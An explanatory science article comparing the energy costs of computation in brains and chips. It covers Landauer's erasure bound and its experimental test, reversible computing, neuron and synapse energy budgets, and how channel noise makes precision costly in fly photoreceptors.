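# Physical limits on computation in brains, silicon chips and carbon nanotubes

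## What brains and chips do when they compute, and the physics they share

Human brains and computer chips both handle information by holding signals as differences in electric charge, changing them and carrying them from place to place, and both give off heat as they work. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers often describe it as a low-energy computer. Yet Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that a neuron spends about 10^8 times the physical minimum energy on computing. The brain can therefore be efficient compared with present-day computers and still be far from the limit set by physics. How much more efficient a brain could be, and whether a silicon or carbon device could surpass it, depends on a few facts of thermodynamics that apply to both cells and circuits, and on many facts about materials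 and construction that apply to only one or the other.

### Neurons and transistors

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and about as many other cells, most of them glia, which support the neurons. A neuron has a cell body, short branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre called the axon that sends them. A thin fatty membrane encloses the cell. Protein pumps in this membrane use ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, to push sodium ions out and bring potassium ions in, and the voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than outside.

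When incoming signals raise this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The voltage rises by about a tenth of a volt and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike or nerve impulse, triggers the same change in the next patch of axon, so it travels to the end of the fibre without fading. There the axon branches and meets other neurons at synapses, narrow gaps that chemical transmitters cross. A spike that reaches a synapse may release a packet of transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell and shifts its voltage slightly up or down, but often the spike releases none. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not it releases transmitter. The receiving neuron adds up thousands of these small voltage shifts, and the sum determines whether it produces its own spike.

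The basic part of a chip is the transistor, a switch controlled by voltage. Current can flow between two of its terminals through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel, which stops electrons or lets them pass. Nearly all digital chips today use CMOS, which pairs transistors of opposite types so that when one connects the output to the power supply, the other disconnects it from ground. A few such pairs make a logic gate. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

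That output is a voltage on a wire. The gate writes a 1 by charging the wire up to the supply voltage, and writes a 0 by draining it to ground, which turns the stored energy into heat. A chip's wires form its interconnect, as axons and dendrites form the brain's. A chip's interconnect can use far more energy than its logic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which draws on a review by Dally and colleagues, gives about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 J) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 65,000 times as much.

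Neurons and transistors both work by moving charge across an energy barrier. Ions cross a membrane when channels open, and electrons cross a strip of silicon when the gate lowers the barrier. The surrounding atoms jostle these charges with energies of the order of k_B T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature (310 K), k_B T is 4.28 × 10^-21 J. A single electron or sodium ion gains that much energy by moving through a potential difference of 27 millivolts, which is not far below the size of a spike. Small signalling devices, whether evolved or engineered, therefore have to work despite thermal noise.

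### The least heat for erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), written at IBM, Rolf Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. He then considered the command "restore to one", which must leave the particle on the right wherever it began. Someone who knows where the particle starts can do this without using any net energy. If it is on the left, they can push it up the hill and recover that energy by braking it on the way down. If it is already on the right, they can leave it alone.

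A computer, however, applies the same routine whatever the bit holds. To reset the bit, that routine must bring the particle to rest on the right from either valley, which requires friction and therefore produces heat. Without friction, the same process run backwards in time would have to take a particle at rest in one spot to two different places under the same forces, but the laws of mechanics allow it only one path.

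The amount of heat follows from counting. Let each valley contain W microscopic arrangements of the particle and everything attached to it. Before the reset the particle may be in either valley, so there are 2W possibilities, and afterwards there are W. Boltzmann's formula gives entropy as k_B times the natural logarithm of the number of possibilities, so the entropy of the bit falls by

k_B ln(2W) − k_B ln(W) = k_B ln 2.

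Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, and the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by taking up heat, at a price of T joules for each unit of entropy. The heat Q released in erasing one bit is therefore at least

Q = k_B T ln 2.

The Landauer bound is 2.87 × 10^-21 J at 300 K (a warm room) and 2.97 × 10^-21 J at 310 K.

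Logic gates merge possibilities in the same way. An AND gate has four possible pairs of inputs, and three of them produce a 0. If all four are equally likely and the circuit keeps only the output, it loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 k_B T of heat. Landauer gave a minimum of 1.18 k_B T for a small three-bit machine built around an AND gate. The correct figure for his machine is also 0.82 k_B T; he seems to have left the answer in bits instead of multiplying by ln 2.

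Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that erasing a truly random bit only moves its entropy into the surroundings, and that one could in principle move it back, much as a slowly compressed gas can expand again and return the work. A machine does waste energy when it erases a bit whose value other information already determines. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, bases his proof of the bound on this point. A computer works out nearly all its bits from other bits, so each is correlated with the rest. When a circuit ejects such a bit into its surroundings, thermal motion scrambles the correlation beyond recovery, and total entropy permanently increases. An ordinary logic gate ejects such a bit whenever it overwrites its previous output.

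For half a century nobody could test the bound because the heat involved is so small. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tested it with a fluorescent bead, 200 nanometres across, drifting in water. Every 10 milliseconds a camera recorded the bead's position, and a computer set voltages that pushed the bead as an energy landscape with two valleys would have at that point. The valleys lay 5 micrometres apart with a hill of 13 k_B T between them. To erase the bit stored in the bead's position, the experimenters lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt. The bead ended in the right valley whichever valley it started in. In a control run without the tilt, the bead ended in either valley at random, so there were two possible states both before and after.

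They calculated the work in each cycle from the track of the bead. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 k_B T for full erasure, against a predicted minimum of ln 2, or 0.69 k_B T, and 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T for the control. Single erasure cycles sometimes took less work than this minimum, because random kicks from the water can help as well as hinder, but the average did not. These figures exclude the camera, lamp and computer, which each used far more energy than the bead, so the apparatus is not an efficient memory. The experiment is still hard to fault as a test of the principle, because the two procedures differ in little except the merging of states, and only the one that merges them still requires work when the cycle slows down.

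The figure of ln 2 assumes that the two valleys are alike. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with unequal valleys in which erasure took less energy than k_B T ln 2. This is consistent with the second law, because moving a particle into the roomier valley cuts the number of arrangements by less than half, so less entropy has to leave.

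### Holding a bit steady

The Landauer bound applies only to erasing a bit. Keeping a bit requires the hill between the valleys to be high enough that heat seldom carries the particle over it. The height of the hill is the barrier energy, E, and the chance that a thermal kick carries the particle across on any one attempt is roughly exp(−E/k_B T). Physicists usually state such energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt, 1.6 × 10^-19 J, is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt.

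Each attempt is very brief, so many can occur in a second, and even a tiny chance of crossing per attempt may be far too large. The table gives values at 310 K and assumes, for illustration, that the particle reaches the barrier 10^12 times a second, about the frequency of atomic vibrations.

| Barrier energy | In units of k_B T | Chance of crossing per attempt | Average time before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
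| 0.1 eV | 3.7 | 2.4 × 10^-2 | 42 picoseconds |
| 0.5 eV | 19 | 7.4 × 10^-9 | 0.13 milliseconds |
| 1 eV | 37 | 5.5 × 10^-17 | 5 hours |
| 1.5 eV | 56 | 4.1 × 10^-25 | 77,000 years |

At a voltage about the size of a spike, a single charge faces a barrier of 0.1 eV. This is too low for storage, because the charge crosses it on about one attempt in 42. With a 1 eV barrier, a single bit would last for hours, but a memory with a billion bits would have an error about every 18 microseconds. This is why Landauer wrote that a bit held by a single particle at room temperature needs a barrier of several electronvolts. Many charges acting together do as well as one charge with a high barrier, since ten charges crossing 0.1 volt in step amount to 1 eV. Brains run on low voltages and rely on many charges acting together in this way.

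A computer can use a high energy barrier without dissipating that much energy, and confusing the two quantities has caused a good deal of misunderstanding in the literature. A barrier of 1 eV is 54 times the Landauer bound at body temperature, but it uses no energy while it stays in place, and raising or lowering it need not dissipate any. In the bead experiment, the barrier was 13 k_B T high, but erasing the bit dissipated only 0.71 k_B T on average. *Fundamental energy limits in the physics of small-scale binary switches* (2014) finds that the minimum energy for flipping a bit depends on the procedure and could in principle be reduced to zero. However, *Information entropy and thermal entropy* (2017) argues that a bit that crosses the barrier must release energy equal to the barrier's full height as heat. An ordinary CMOS circuit does dissipate the energy that lifts its signals above the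 noise each time it switches, because engineers design it to drain its wires to ground.

### Computing without erasing

If heat comes from discarding information, a machine that discards none might avoid the bound. Landauer considered this in 1961 and thought such a machine impractical. It would have to record every intermediate result, which would fill its memory, and erasing those records would release the heat the machine had avoided. Charles Bennett later solved this problem with a machine that runs its program while keeping every record, copies the answer into a blank register, and then runs the program backwards, removing each record by reversing the step that made it. Only the input and the answer remain. Bennett explains that copying into a blank register is also reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy restores the blank.

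A reversible computer keeps its information and can recover most of its signal energy. Irreversible computing discards information, and in ordinary circuits it turns the signal energy into heat at each step. All mainstream chips compute irreversibly. A neuron appears to do so as well, since it reduces thousands of inputs to a spike or no spike and lets ions flow down their electrochemical gradients in the process. Some natural processes come close to reversible computing; Bennett gives the copying of DNA into RNA as an example.

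Frank states that there is no known technology-independent lower limit on the energy a reversible computation uses. Bennett describes machines that an outside force drives through thermal noise. The energy they lose per step falls in proportion to the force, but the machines also slow down, and the loss reaches zero only when they stop. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, adds that correcting errors also takes energy. These savings are therefore possible in principle, but a fast, practical machine may not be able to achieve them in full.

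A claim that a brain or chip is "near the limit" is unclear unless it specifies whether the limit is thermodynamic or engineering. A thermodynamic limit follows from the laws of physics and holds for any device, whereas an engineering limit holds for a particular technology. The Landauer bound is a thermodynamic limit on devices that erase bits, and its value depends on temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) gives the switching energy of a modern computer as about 10^-17 J, a 2017 figure that is some 3,500 times the Landauer bound at 300 K. Irreversible CMOS may never close that gap, because it has to switch reliably and charge its wires, but a different kind of device might close most of it.

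Energy per operation is only one measure of a computer, along with speed and density. In the experiment of Jun and colleagues, an erasure that lasted 15 seconds still required about 2.1 k_B T, three times the bound, and only slower cycles came closer to it. A transistor switches more than a trillion times faster. Devices packed close together must also get rid of their heat. None of these quantities measures what a machine can do. Sandberg notes that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The brain's hardware could surely sort the list faster, but human thought does not use it that way.

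### What 20 watts can pay for

Karbowski (2024), in *Information thermodynamics*, gives the brain's power as 10 to 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives it as 15 to 25 watts at 37.3 °C (310 K). A value of 20 watts is within both ranges and can be used in estimates for the brain.

The number of synapses is less certain. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that the human cortex has about 10^14 dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most of its excitatory synapses sit. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, or about 3 × 10^14 synapses in roughly half a litre of cortex. Sandberg uses 8,000 synapses per neuron, which gives about 7 × 10^14 for 86 billion neurons. The range 10^14 to 10^15 covers all three figures.

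The largest number of bits that the brain could erase in a second is its power divided by the Landauer bound:

20 W ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Published versions of this calculation do not always agree. Sandberg uses 1.3 × 10^-21 J for the bound at body temperature and gets 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second, which is 2.4 times the correct figure. The bound has the value he uses at about 136 K, far below body temperature.

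Divided among the brain's synapses, the ceiling allows each one between 7 million and 67 million erasures a second. This is generous, because the brain could reach the ceiling only by using all its energy to erase bits, at the minimum possible energy per bit. Keeping neurons charged and ready to fire takes at least half of the brain's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). The ceiling also applies only to steps that erase bits. How far below it the brain works depends on what counts as an operation, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* alone cites a range from 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second.

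## The energy cost of a nerve impulse

Neurons spend much of their energy on moving ions, and each spike moves many of them. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used this energy use to estimate how much a brain can compute. Signals have to travel from synapse to synapse, so a brain with a fixed power supply can carry its spikes only a limited total distance each second. To find that distance, he needed to know how much energy it takes to send one spike along one millimetre of axon.

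### One millimetre of axon

Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that leaves a short stretch of membrane bare about every millimetre. These bare stretches are called nodes of Ranvier. A spike jumps from one node to the next, and Merkle took one such jump as his basic step.

A cell membrane is a thin insulating film between two salty fluids, which makes it a capacitor. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, or 10^-14 farads per square micrometre. Merkle assumed a small node, 2 micrometres long with 30 square micrometres of membrane, which has a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 F. The stretch insulated by myelin beyond it is 500 times as long, but myelin lowers the capacitance per unit area about 250 times, so the stretch has only twice the node's capacitance, 6 × 10^-13 F. The total for one millimetre of axon is 9 × 10^-13 F.

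For the voltage he took a resting neuron at 60 millivolts below its surroundings. Sodium is also more concentrated outside the cell than inside, which pushes sodium ions inwards as hard as another 50 millivolts would, so the total is 0.11 V. A capacitor at voltage V holds an energy of ½CV², which here gives

½ × (9 × 10^-13 F) × (0.11 V)² = 5.4 × 10^-15 J.

Merkle rounded this to 5 × 10^-15 J and treated it as lost each time a spike passes. He estimated that the brain uses 25 watts but counted only 10, because he thought much of the energy does no useful computing. Ten watts is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 steps a second, or a combined distance of 2 billion kilometres for all the spikes in the brain. He expected the true figure to be lower, since thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy, but he thought his estimate was unlikely to be off by more than a factor of ten.

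### How many synapses a millimetre serves

Because distance is an awkward measure of computing, Merkle converted it into synapse operations by estimating how many synapses a signal passes per millimetre. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and therefore up to 2 × 10^15 synapse operations a second.

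The argument includes only the synapses along a single path, but a spike uses energy in every branch it enters. Within the cortex, an axon branches many times and forms synapses all along its branches. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives the average human cortical neuron 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres of axon, or 175 per millimetre. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) describes a rodent neuron with about 8,000 synapses on 40 millimetres, or 200 per millimetre. For axons of this kind, Merkle's conversion is too low by a factor of nearly two hundred.

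An impulse also takes more energy to travel a millimetre along these branches, so the brain cannot necessarily carry out two hundred times as many operations. Most of the branches are thin and have no myelin. At the average diameter Lennie uses, 0.3 micrometres, a millimetre without myelin has 940 square micrometres of membrane and a capacitance of 9.4 × 10^-12 F, ten times that of the step in Merkle's calculation.

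Myelin may also save less energy inside the cortex than Merkle's figures imply. Lennie reports a simulation by Michael Häusser and Arnd Roth in which 100 millimetres of myelinated cortical axon needed 1.8 billion sodium ions per spike, 76% of Lennie's estimate for bare axon. This is far outside Merkle's margin of error, although Lennie cautions that little is known about the electrical properties of these fibres.

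### Why ion pumping costs so much

The membrane pump exports three sodium ions and imports two potassium ions for each molecule of ATP it uses. Attwell and Laughlin equate 10.5 molecules of ATP with 200 k_B T, so one molecule supplies about 19 k_B T, or 8.2 × 10^-20 J (0.51 eV). At the voltages they assume, the pump moves each sodium ion out against the equivalent of 120 millivolts and each potassium ion in against 30 millivolts. One cycle therefore stores 3 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.42 eV, about four fifths of the energy the ATP supplies, so even a perfect pump would only slightly reduce the energy needed for a spike.

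A spike uses a lot of energy because it moves so many ions. Raising the voltage across one square micrometre of membrane by 100 millivolts takes about 6,200 sodium ions, and a spike does this along the whole axon. For 40 millimetres of bare axon 0.3 micrometres across, that comes to 236 million ions. Pumping each ion back out takes the energy from a third of an ATP molecule, which is only about nine times the Landauer bound.

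The formula ½CV² understates the energy a nerve impulse uses. It gives the energy in the membrane's electric field, but the pump must push every ion back against both the full voltage and the difference in concentration. During an impulse, about 620,000 sodium ions must enter Merkle's millimetre of myelinated axon, and pumping them out uses 1.7 × 10^-14 J of ATP, three times his figure.

A spike also takes more energy when its sodium and potassium currents overlap. The spike ends when potassium flows out and brings the voltage down. If potassium starts to leave while sodium is still entering, the two currents cancel electrically, so more sodium has to enter to produce the same rise in voltage, and the pumps must then return all of it. Alan Hodgkin estimated in 1975 that four times the minimum amount of sodium enters the squid's giant axon, and for decades researchers applied this factor to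 mammals as well.

### An energy budget for the rat

Attwell and Laughlin estimated the energy a spike uses in a typical rodent neuron by counting the ions that cross its membranes and calculating how much ATP the pump needs to move them back. Charging the axon, cell body and dendrites takes at least 288 million sodium ions. They multiplied this number by Hodgkin's factor of four and divided by the three sodium ions pumped per ATP, to get 380 million ATP molecules per spike.

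The spike also triggers energy use at the synapses. The estimate assumes that a quarter of the 8,000 synapses release a packet of transmitter. Each release lets about 400,000 sodium ions into the receiving cell and uses 164,000 ATP molecules, including those needed to recycle the transmitter. The 2,000 releases together use 3.3 × 10^8 ATP molecules, which brings the total for the spike and its effects to 7.1 × 10^8, or about 6 × 10^-11 J.

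A neuron that never fires still needs energy, because sodium leaks in through its resting membrane. Pumping it out uses 3.4 × 10^8 ATP molecules a second, and a neighbouring glial cell uses another 1.0 × 10^8. One second of rest therefore uses more than half as much ATP as one spike. At four spikes a second, the budget for resting and firing comes to 30 micromoles of ATP per minute per gram of grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, dendrites and most synapses. Attwell and Laughlin added 10 micromoles for work unrelated to signalling, such as replacing proteins and fats. The total of 40 micromoles is within the measured range of 33 to 50.

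One of the largest parts of the energy budget turned out to be wrong, even though the total was correct. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced Hodgkin's factor with measurements from mammals. In the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, sodium entry during a spike is only 1.24 times the minimum. With that value, carrying a spike uses 1.2 × 10^8 ATP molecules, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. The share of signalling energy used by spikes drops from 47% to 21%, while the share used by the receiving side of synapses rises from 34% to 50% and the share used by resting potentials rises from 13% to 20%.

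The corrected budget of 27 micromoles per gram per minute is below the measured range and fits the measurements less well than the faulty budget did. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely reason is the uncertain energy cost of upkeep. Synapses may also account for some of the missing energy. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* accepts the lower cost of spikes but suggests that budgets may have set the cost of recycling transmitter packets too low, since nerve terminals retrieve them much less efficiently when ATP production stops. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early budgets also probably assumed that too few synapses release transmitter. Correcting that assumption would raise the synaptic share further.

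### What a human cortex can afford

Human cortical neurons are larger and more thinly spread than those of rats. Lennie therefore scaled up the energy estimate for rodents, assuming 2.5 times the length of axon and dendrite, 17,500 synapses per neuron, and transmitter release at half of them. On these assumptions, a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, or 2 × 10^-10 J. Just over half of this energy goes to the currents the spike causes in receiving cells, and a third to its passage along the axon.

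He then estimated how many such spikes the cortex can power. He calculated from its rate of glucose uptake that the human cortex makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute, equivalent to about 4.6 watts. Experiments that block the membrane pumps suggest that pumping uses half of this, 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 0.4 × 10^21 for spikes. Divided among 19 billion neurons, this is enough for each to fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

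If a neuron needs to fire at 50 spikes a second to send a strong signal, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to do so at any moment, and the rest must stay silent. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The figure of 0.16 spikes a second is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. Lennie obtained 0.94 by combining several assumptions that favour a higher rate. His calculation also predates the correction for sodium entry, which would raise his main estimate to about 0.2. All these values are still well below the four spikes a second that Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rats.

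Lennie's calculation also shows where Merkle's goes wrong. Dividing Lennie's energy per spike by 17,500 synapses gives 1.1 × 10^-14 J per synaptic event, only about twice Merkle's figure for a synapse operation. The figures are close largely by luck, because Merkle assumed far too few synapses and far too little energy per millimetre, and the two errors nearly cancel. The difference in power matters much more. Merkle allowed 10 watts for spikes, while Lennie's estimate leaves about 0.6 watts for them in the cortex. That is enough for some 5 × 10^13 synaptic events a second there, about one fortieth of Merkle's limit for the whole brain.

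### The cost of staying ready

Published estimates of how the brain divides its energy are hard to compare because researchers classify energy uses differently. Attwell and Laughlin count the energy used to maintain resting potentials as signalling, but *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on more recent budgets, counts it as non-signalling. The table puts four budgets on a common basis, as approximate percentages of the tissue's total energy use. "Other upkeep" covers work such as replacing proteins and fats.

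| Budget | Tissue | Carrying spikes | Synapses | Resting potentials | Other upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent grey matter | 35 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Lennie | Human cortex | 6 | 8 | 38 | 48 |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cortex | 16 | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Jamadar and colleagues | Grey matter | 9 | 61 | 20 | 11 |

Resting potentials and other upkeep take between 31% and 86% of the energy, depending on the budget. Lennie's share is the highest because he assigned half of the cortex's energy to work other than pumping ions, and because the neurons in his estimate are large and have more membrane to keep charged. The two rodent budgets assume a lower cost for other upkeep and a much higher firing rate.

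Direct measurements of the energy used for other upkeep are scarce. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that give cells their shape accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%. Making proteins used little. Because a young brain is still growing, an adult brain may well use less energy to build cell components.

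Upkeep takes an even larger share of the energy in white matter, which consists mainly of myelinated axons. According to Jamadar and colleagues, maintaining resting potentials uses 58% of white matter's energy and other upkeep 24%, while spikes in its axons use about 1%. Merkle based his calculation on these axons, but his formula leaves out nearly all of their energy use. Jamadar and colleagues also estimate that a demanding mental task raises the brain's total energy use only about 5% above its resting level.

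### Communication and computation

All of these budgets divide energy by the physical process that uses it. Levy and Calvert divided it by purpose, separating the energy used to compute inside a neuron from the energy used to send the result elsewhere. They defined computation mathematically, as a function whose yield in bits per joule one can maximise, and then tallied the human cortex's energy use to match that definition.

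The preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, which is 35 times as much. Both figures measure energy in the form of ATP, whereas the familiar 20 watts measures energy in the glucose that the brain takes in. Cells lose much of that energy as heat when they use glucose to make ATP. Based on Lennie's figures for glucose use, the whole brain makes about 10 watts of ATP.

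The ratio of 35 depends heavily on the estimate for computation. An earlier version of the paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at more than 20 times as much. The later version halved the estimate for computation but changed the estimate for communication by only about half a watt. The exact ratio is therefore less certain than the conclusion that communication uses far more energy than computation, as Levy and Calvert define the two.

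Levy and Calvert's result can seem to contradict the other budgets because it depends on the accounting boundary, which determines what energy use counts as part of a computation. They counted only the work inside the neuron. Jamadar and colleagues attribute five times as much of grey matter's energy use to synaptic transmission as to spikes, which would suggest that receiving a message takes more energy than sending it. However, a synapse both delivers a message and contributes to the sum that the receiving neuron computes, so its energy can be counted under either purpose. The 3.5 watts must also include more than the spikes themselves, for which Lennie's budget leaves only a few tenths of a watt.

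Their definition can be tested against real neurons. In their model, a neuron gets the most bits per joule when it takes about 2,000 synaptic transmissions to make it fire. A separate estimate of the number in real neurons is 2,500. The match is encouraging, but one number that agrees to within 25% is modest support for a theory of what neurons have evolved to do.

### Comparing a spike with the Landauer bound

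Merkle's millimetre step uses 5.4 × 10^-15 J, about 1.8 million times the Landauer bound at body temperature. The ratio is this large mainly because the step moves some 620,000 ions, each with an energy of only about three Landauer bounds in his formula. A nervous system could lower the ratio by much only by charging less membrane per millimetre, with thinner fibres or better insulation.

The bound of k_B T ln 2 applies only to erasing information, and carrying a signal from one place to another need not erase any. As a spike moves along an axon, the membrane behind it returns to rest, but the membrane ahead now holds the same information. No known law of physics sets a minimum of k_B T ln 2 for each millimetre of travel, so the ratio does not mean that an axon uses 1.8 million times the energy that physics requires. The ratio also depends on the distance chosen, and would be 3.6 million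 if the same message travelled two millimetres.

The ratio also does not give the energy per bit, because a spike does not carry a fixed amount of information. In their 2020 version, Levy and Calvert estimate the rate at a little over 7 bits a second per neuron. If 19 billion neurons share the later figure of 0.1 watts for computation, each bit takes about 7 × 10^-13 J, or 250 million times the Landauer bound, which is consistent with the factor of 10^8 that Levy and Calvert report. This is more than a hundred times Merkle's ratio, even though it excludes the energy used for communication, because it divides energy by bits of output instead of by millimetres.

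## How noise limits small neurons: the fly's eye and the thinnest axon

Noise accounts for part of the gap between a neuron's energy use per bit and the Landauer bound. A neuron signals through protein channels that open and close at random, and it can make a signal more precise only by using more channels, which takes more ions and ATP. A very small neuron or a very thin axon may have too few channels for the randomness to average out. Biologists have measured how much energy precision requires in flies' eyes, and have used computer models to find how thin an axon can be before random channel openings make its signals unreliable.

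### The price of a bit in a fly's eye

A fly's photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, signal with a smoothly varying voltage instead of spikes. Light opens channels that let positive ions in, so the voltage inside the cell rises and falls with the brightness. The photoreceptor passes this graded signal across chemical synapses to a second cell. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used the blowfly *Calliphora vicina* to estimate how much ATP each stage uses per bit of information. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) applied the same approach to four species of fly.

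Researchers pushed a fine electrode into a photoreceptor of a living fly and kept the cell in the dark for at least 20 minutes. They then lit it so dimly that it responded to single photons, each of which causes a small bump in voltage. They counted the bumps to find how many photons the cell was catching, then removed grey filters to raise that number by known factors. Next they made the light flicker at random and repeated the same half-second of flicker 50 times. The average of the 50 responses is the signal, because the noise differs each time and cancels out. Subtracting this average from a single response leaves the noise.

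Claude Shannon's formula converts the two into an information rate:

I = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df,

where S(f) and N(f) are the power of the signal and of the noise at frequency f. Where the signal has three times the power of the noise, each hertz of bandwidth carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits a second. Where it has 15 times the power, each hertz carries 4.

To estimate the cell's energy use, researchers injected a small current and measured how far the voltage moved, which gives the resistance of the membrane. Their model of the cell has light-gated channels, which pull the voltage towards −5 millivolts, and potassium channels, which pull it towards −85. The resistance determines the channels' total conductance, and the voltage determines how that total divides between the two kinds. From these they could calculate the flow of ions and how fast the pump must work to counter it. The pump moves one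 net charge for each ATP molecule, so its current gives the rate of ATP use.

In bright light, a blowfly photoreceptor transmitted about 955 bits a second and used 7 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second. A different method, based on the retina's oxygen use, gave a similar figure of 6.5 × 10^9. Each bit therefore used about 7 million ATP molecules, or 6 × 10^-13 J, roughly 200 million times the Landauer bound. This is close to the 250 million calculated from Levy and Calvert's figures for human cortical neurons, although the cells have little in common and the two estimates count different things.

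Transmitting a bit takes much less energy at a synapse. BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse* gives 10,000 molecules, based on the 1998 measurements, which is about 280,000 times the bound. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues, including Laughlin, cite the same measurements in a 2002 paper but give a figure of more than 100,000 molecules. The number of synapses working in parallel may explain some of the difference, because Laughlin showed in *Energy and the Designs of Brains* that the energy per bit rises with that number.

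The Landauer bound ignores distance and the size of the sensors that detect a signal. *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling* (2022) includes both. For a signal that spreads by diffusion over one micrometre between sensors about 10 nanometres in size, the minimum is around 10^4 k_B T per bit, or about 530 ATP molecules. A synapse that uses 10,000 ATP molecules per bit is within a factor of twenty of this minimum, while a photoreceptor uses about 14,000 times the minimum. The comparison is rough, since neither cell matches the assumed arrangement, but it suggests that much of the gap between a synapse's energy use and the Landauer bound comes from having to send a signal across a cell with parts of molecular size.

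### Why precision is expensive

Suppose a cell signals through N channels, and each is open with probability p, independently of the others. On average Np of them are open, and this number varies with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). The noise relative to the signal is therefore

√((1 − p)/(Np)),

a formula that White, Rubinstein and Kay derive in *Channel noise in neurons*. If p is 0.1, 100 channels give a noise of 30%, 400 give 15% and 10,000 give 3%. Halving the noise takes four times as many channels, and so four times the ions and the ATP. Even with p at 0.5, reducing the noise to one part in 256, the precision of an 8-bit number, takes some 65,000 channels.

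Adding channels increases a cell's energy use faster than its information rate. If a cell's signal has 15 times the power of its noise over a bandwidth of 100 hertz, it can send 400 bits a second. Quadrupling the number of channels halves the size of the noise, which cuts the noise power to a quarter. The signal-to-noise power ratio rises to 60 and the information rate to 593 bits a second. The cell now uses four times the energy to send 48% more information, so each bit takes 2.7 times as much energy.

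A cell also uses more energy to respond faster. The time its membrane takes to charge is roughly the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. To shorten that time, the cell has to open more channels, which lowers the resistance but lets more ions leak through.

Niven and colleagues found the expected pattern in their four fly species. In bright light, the photoreceptors of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* reached about 200 bits a second, those of its larger relative *D. virilis* about 510, and those of the blowfly and the flesh fly about 1,000. A fivefold rise in the information rate took about 25 times the energy. Overall, energy use grew as the maximum information rate to the power of 1.7, so doubling the rate would take about 3.2 times the energy. Niven and colleagues acknowledge that four species are too few to establish the exponent, but energy use clearly rose faster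 than the information rate.

A fast cell also uses a lot of energy when it has no signal to transmit. In the dark, a blowfly photoreceptor uses about 2 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second, twenty times as many as a fruit fly's. The dark currents in a blowfly's eyes account for about 2% of its resting metabolism. In dim light, the cell still uses this baseline energy but transmits few bits, so each bit takes about ten times as much energy as in daylight.

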